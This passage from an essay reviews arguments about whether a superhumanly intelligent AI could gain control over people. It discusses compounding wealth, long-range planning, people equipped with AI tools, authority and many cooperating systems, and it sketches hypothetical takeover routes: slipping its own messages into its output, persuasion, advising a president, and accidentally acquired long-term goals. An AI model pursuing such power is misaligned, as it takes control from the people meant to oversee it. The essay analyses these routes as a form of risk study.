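Grace illustrates the assumption with two people, Charlotte and David. If Charlotte has more control than David today, her share may grow, since power helps people get more power. The argument that a superhuman AI would gain control depends on a different claim, that if Charlotte is more intelligent, she will overtake David even if he starts with far more control. Human careers give this claim little support. Grace observes that people who become very rich or famous through mental ability are often writers,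 actors or comedians, who display it to an audience, and less often scientists and engineers, who use it to make decisions about the world. She allows that this may reflect which fields give most of the rewards to a few winners.

A small advantage can still become decisive if it compounds. Suppose AI systems start with 0.1 per cent of the world's wealth and their holdings grow 10 per cent a year relative to everyone else's. They will own half of all wealth after about 72 years. If their holdings double each year relative to everyone else's, it will take about ten years.

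This works only if the systems keep what they earn. Grace thinks their owners will probably take the proceeds, since an AI doesn't need wages to motivate it. An AI that writes advertisements could gain some influence by slipping its own message into them, but this would be a slow way to accumulate power. In the experiments with AI-run businesses, the money went to the developers and hosts, which fits her expectation. But owners could let a successful system reinvest its profits, and competition might push them to.

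Distrust would also hold AI systems back. Employers would hesitate to give an important job to a system whose values they cannot check, even if it performed as well as a person. Persuasion could remove this obstacle, though not a lack of money. Grace imagines AI systems that own nothing and cannot vote, but make moving claims to be an oppressed minority, so there is a constant risk that people will willingly hand them power. They are stopped in her scenario because everyone understands what they are after. Her objection therefore holds up well for a system that people distrust, but much less well for one they like.

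### Long plans

Barak and Edelman argue that intelligence becomes less useful as plans get longer. Their example is weather forecasting. Sophisticated models do much better than simple rules for a few days ahead, but the advantage shrinks as the forecast extends, until even the best model does no better than the seasonal average.

If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measurements ten times as accurate let a forecaster see only about a week further ahead with the same error. Measurements a thousand times as accurate add about 20 days. If politics and business behave in the same way, an AI far more intelligent than any human might see only slightly further ahead. Barak and Edelman conclude that AI would make a much better engineer than chief executive.

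They also expected long plans to be hard to learn. An AI that trains by trial and error learns from its successes, so it needs to succeed occasionally. If each step of a plan has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, a random attempt at a 100-step plan avoids every dead end about 37 per cent of the time, but a 1,000-step attempt does so only once in about 23,000 tries. In chess a program can return to an earlier position and try again, which is impossible with an election or a war.

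The objection is convincing against a secret scheme that depends on predicting everyone's moves for ten years, but people who gain power seldom have one. A party leader may collect money and allies, which are useful whatever happens, and respond to events a little better than rivals do. An advantage of 1 per cent a month, kept up for ten years, multiplies someone's resources by 3.3 relative to everyone else's, and requires no forecast longer than a month. A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay added that an AI has to find only one plan that works, whereas Barak and Edelman have to show that none exists. That is true, though a failed attempt may alert people and end the AI's chances.

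Evidence from AI systems is mixed. The best models fall far short of the estimated human potential in the year-long vending machine simulation, so current models are evidently not exceptional at long-term planning. But if that estimate is right, skill can still matter over a year, at least in that simplified market.

### Humans with AI tools

An AI that sought control would face people who have AI of their own. Barak and Edelman therefore think the relevant contest is between AI systems with long-term goals and humans who use AI systems with short-term goals, such as writing a piece of software or designing a bridge. They imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, and the other run entirely by AI. To win control, they argue, an AI would have to be more powerful than the human-led kind of firm, not just more powerful than people are today.

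Tools could help people defend themselves too. Barak and Edelman suggest that AI could help prove mathematically that important software has no security flaws, which would protect it from both human criminals and AI. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, so people could use advice they could never have worked out themselves. Undergraduates learn quantum mechanics, which humanity took thousands of years to discover, in a few years.

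Grace makes a similar point about calculators. Someone who can multiply large numbers in their head has an advantage in a supermarket, where getting out a calculator is a nuisance, but hardly any when buying a house. If people have tools for every important task, an AI with the same abilities built in may be faster only at brief, trivial tasks.

Evidence from chess counts against this objection. Barak and Edelman note that in the 1990s and 2000s, a human working with a chess program could consistently beat a program playing alone. No major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since programs improved sharply around 2017, presumably because the human no longer added anything. A reader of Grace's essay argued more generally that if AI is better than people, two AIs will outperform a person and an AI.

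People may remain useful for longer in politics and business, where the goal is often in dispute and someone has to decide what counts as winning. The objection's greater weakness is that it assumes the tools are loyal. Barak and Edelman argue that a system built for short tasks has no long-term goals, but concede in a footnote that training on short tasks could accidentally produce an AI with such goals. If the programs guarding a bank's computers were copies of the program attacking them, the bank might not have much of an advantage.

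### Capability and power

The title of The Ezra Klein Show's 2026 interview with the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, *Intelligence Isn't Power*, summarises another objection. Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor set out their position in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but over decades, and call it a tool that people "can and should remain in control of". They think superintelligence, as most people imagine it, is an incoherent idea.

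Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, explain that an AI system affects the world only when people build it into products, adopt those products and reorganise their work around them. Many limits on its power therefore lie outside the system. An AI that redesigned its own code would still need permission to treat patients or move money. For this reason, they don't expect even self-improving AI to lead to superintelligence.

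In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take the prospect of rapid progress more seriously but still expect institutions to set the pace. For example, they say AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will take years unless regulators and researchers find a faster way to run them. Kapoor and his colleagues also report that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers that leading AI agents had produced, and they see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Gaining control of a country would presumably be an open-ended task.

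Some of these barriers, such as the wait for drug approval, would slow down a law-abiding company more than an AI that was willing to break the law to gain control. Physical limits would slow down both, since factories and laboratories take time to build.

People may also remove the barriers themselves. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues that the race to build superhuman AI rests on the belief that intelligence equals power, and that every company and country expects to hold that power itself. Someone who believes this has a strong reason to give an AI more access before a rival does. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their view as a prescription as well as a prediction, and it has to be both here because outside limits work only if people keep them in place.

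The writer Scott Alexander replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which disputes six of their claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without giving it the right goals. One disagreement has since become partly testable. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially in teams, at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander answered that humans evolved on the savannah, where nobody competed at forecasting, so they are unlikely to be near the limit of what is possible. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that human intelligence is special because of people's mastery of tools, including AI, rather than their biology. They think trained teams with fairly simple tools can forecast almost as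 well as the available data allow.

In forecasting, Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems. In spring 2025, the professionals led by about 20 points per question. The prediction therefore holds for teams so far, but a tie could mean either that both sides have reached the limit of forecasting accuracy or that AI is passing people as it improves. Only later contests can show which. The prediction looks weaker for persuasion. A model persuaded people to give about three times as much extra money to charity as professional canvassers did, though giving away a few pence does not seriously harm a person's interests.

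### Authority

Patel attributes power more to authority and trust than to clever scheming. A president, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the government legitimate. Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead us because their designers made them to reward strategic reasoning. AI companies currently train their systems on valuable tasks such as programming, and he doubts that skill at these tasks is closely related to gaining power.

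The evidence on leadership shows that talking a lot and wanting to lead help people gain authority. But a person can also use someone else's authority. Pizarro gave orders through a captive emperor, and an AI could have similar influence by advising a president who trusted it and rarely disagreed with it. Its position would be weak if the president could switch it off or consult another system, but stronger if the whole government depended on it.

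Patel expects companies run by AI to outcompete everyone else through better products and lower costs. He considers this more likely than a single AI outwitting humanity, but it could also leave people with little control.

### How far human data can be stretched

Intelligence could be linked to power much more strongly among machines than among people, simply because machines could differ more in intelligence. If each standard deviation of intelligence raises someone's standing by 0.31 of a standard deviation, as for Swedish chief executives, and luck, charm and everything else vary as they do now, intelligence accounts for about 10 per cent of the differences in standing. If the standard deviation of intelligence were four times as large and nothing else changed, it would account for 63 per cent. A weak correlation among people therefore does not rule out a decisive advantage for a machine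 far more intelligent than any person.

Grace doubts that the human range is so narrow. She points out that in chess, the gap between the best and worst players is about as large as the gap between an ordinary amateur and a program that moves at random. If the same is true of the abilities that bring power, the modest rewards that very able people receive are good evidence that even greater ability would also bring modest rewards. But nobody has a rating scale for political strategy, so we don't know whether the human range is as wide there.

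The Swedish line can't be reliably extended to a superhuman AI, because no person has ever scored anywhere near that level and the line could bend in either direction. If it stayed straight, an AI ten standard deviations above the human average, with a hypothetical IQ of 250, would have an expected standing of 0.31 × 10 = 3.1 standard deviations above average. That is about where the typical chief executive of a large Swedish company stands on income, so the AI would be rich but would not control anything beyond a company. The calculation also assumes that the AI has the health, charm and connections of an average Swedish man.

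People's talents also depend on what they inherit and have time to learn, so very few people are exceptional in several ways at once. But developers can train a single AI system in science, negotiation and charm, and once they succeed, they can make as many copies as their computers will run. Barak and Edelman calculate that an office worker reads about 2 million tokens (words or parts of words) a year, while developers train a model on a trillion or so. The worker would need about 500,000 years to read that many, not the 5 million given in the essay.

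So far, though, developers have not built a model with this combination of abilities. Models can argue better than champion debaters but have lost money in business. Training can combine abilities in one model only if someone knows how to do it and has a reason to.

An AI can also work faster than any human, and this speed accounted for much of the models' lead over the debaters. Speed helps most when thinking or writing is the slow part of the job, and less when the AI has to wait for a court, a harvest or a customer.

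Despite these strengths, an AI has no legal standing of its own. Even a destitute person can own property, sign a contract, vote and sue, and everyone in the Nordic studies had such rights. An AI has to rely on a person or company to hold its money and rent its servers, who can usually take both back. The human evidence may therefore overstate how much power a highly intelligent AI would gain, because it comes entirely from people who could legally keep what they earned.

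### One system or many

Grace argues that the outcome depends on how much thinking AI systems do in total and how much of it they direct towards gaining power. Systems that together were slightly more capable than von Neumann probably could not take over the world, but systems as capable as a million present-day civilisations probably could.

Most of the objections hold for a single system somewhat more intelligent than the best humans. It would face billions of people who own nearly everything, have laws and armies, and use AI themselves. Grace adds that someone twice as clever doesn't get technology twice as good, because each person contributes almost nothing to the technology everyone shares. The system might become a rich company's best employee. The human evidence doesn't offer the same reassurance about a single system vastly more intelligent than people, because it includes nothing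 comparable.

A large number of AI systems would resemble a society more than a person. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) accepts that culture and technology may explain human dominance better than individual intelligence does, but argues that AI systems can also form groups and develop technology. They could share what they learn by copying it, which is faster and more exact than teaching. Grace attributes human success to people pooling their knowledge and cooperating. She thinks AI systems would probably be better than people at both, which makes her explanation a reason to expect a great deal from AI.

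Many AI systems might not act together. Copies with the same goal might, but systems belonging to rival companies and governments could have opposing instructions, and those in the simulated market undercut one another and broke agreements. Grace compares AI systems to corporations, which pursue goals, seek power and can do far more than any individual, yet have not taken over the world. This is partly because corporations are made up of people, who can refuse an order, report a crime or resign. A company that replaced its staff with AI would lose that restraint unless the AI could and would refuse too.

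AI systems' lack of property and votes would protect people less if there were many such systems. If companies let AI manage their money because it earns more, and governments let it write their policies because it writes better ones, the systems could control most decisions while owning nothing. People would still have the legal right to take the work back, but they might be unable to use that right if nobody remembered how to do the work, or if any country that took it back fell behind its rivals.
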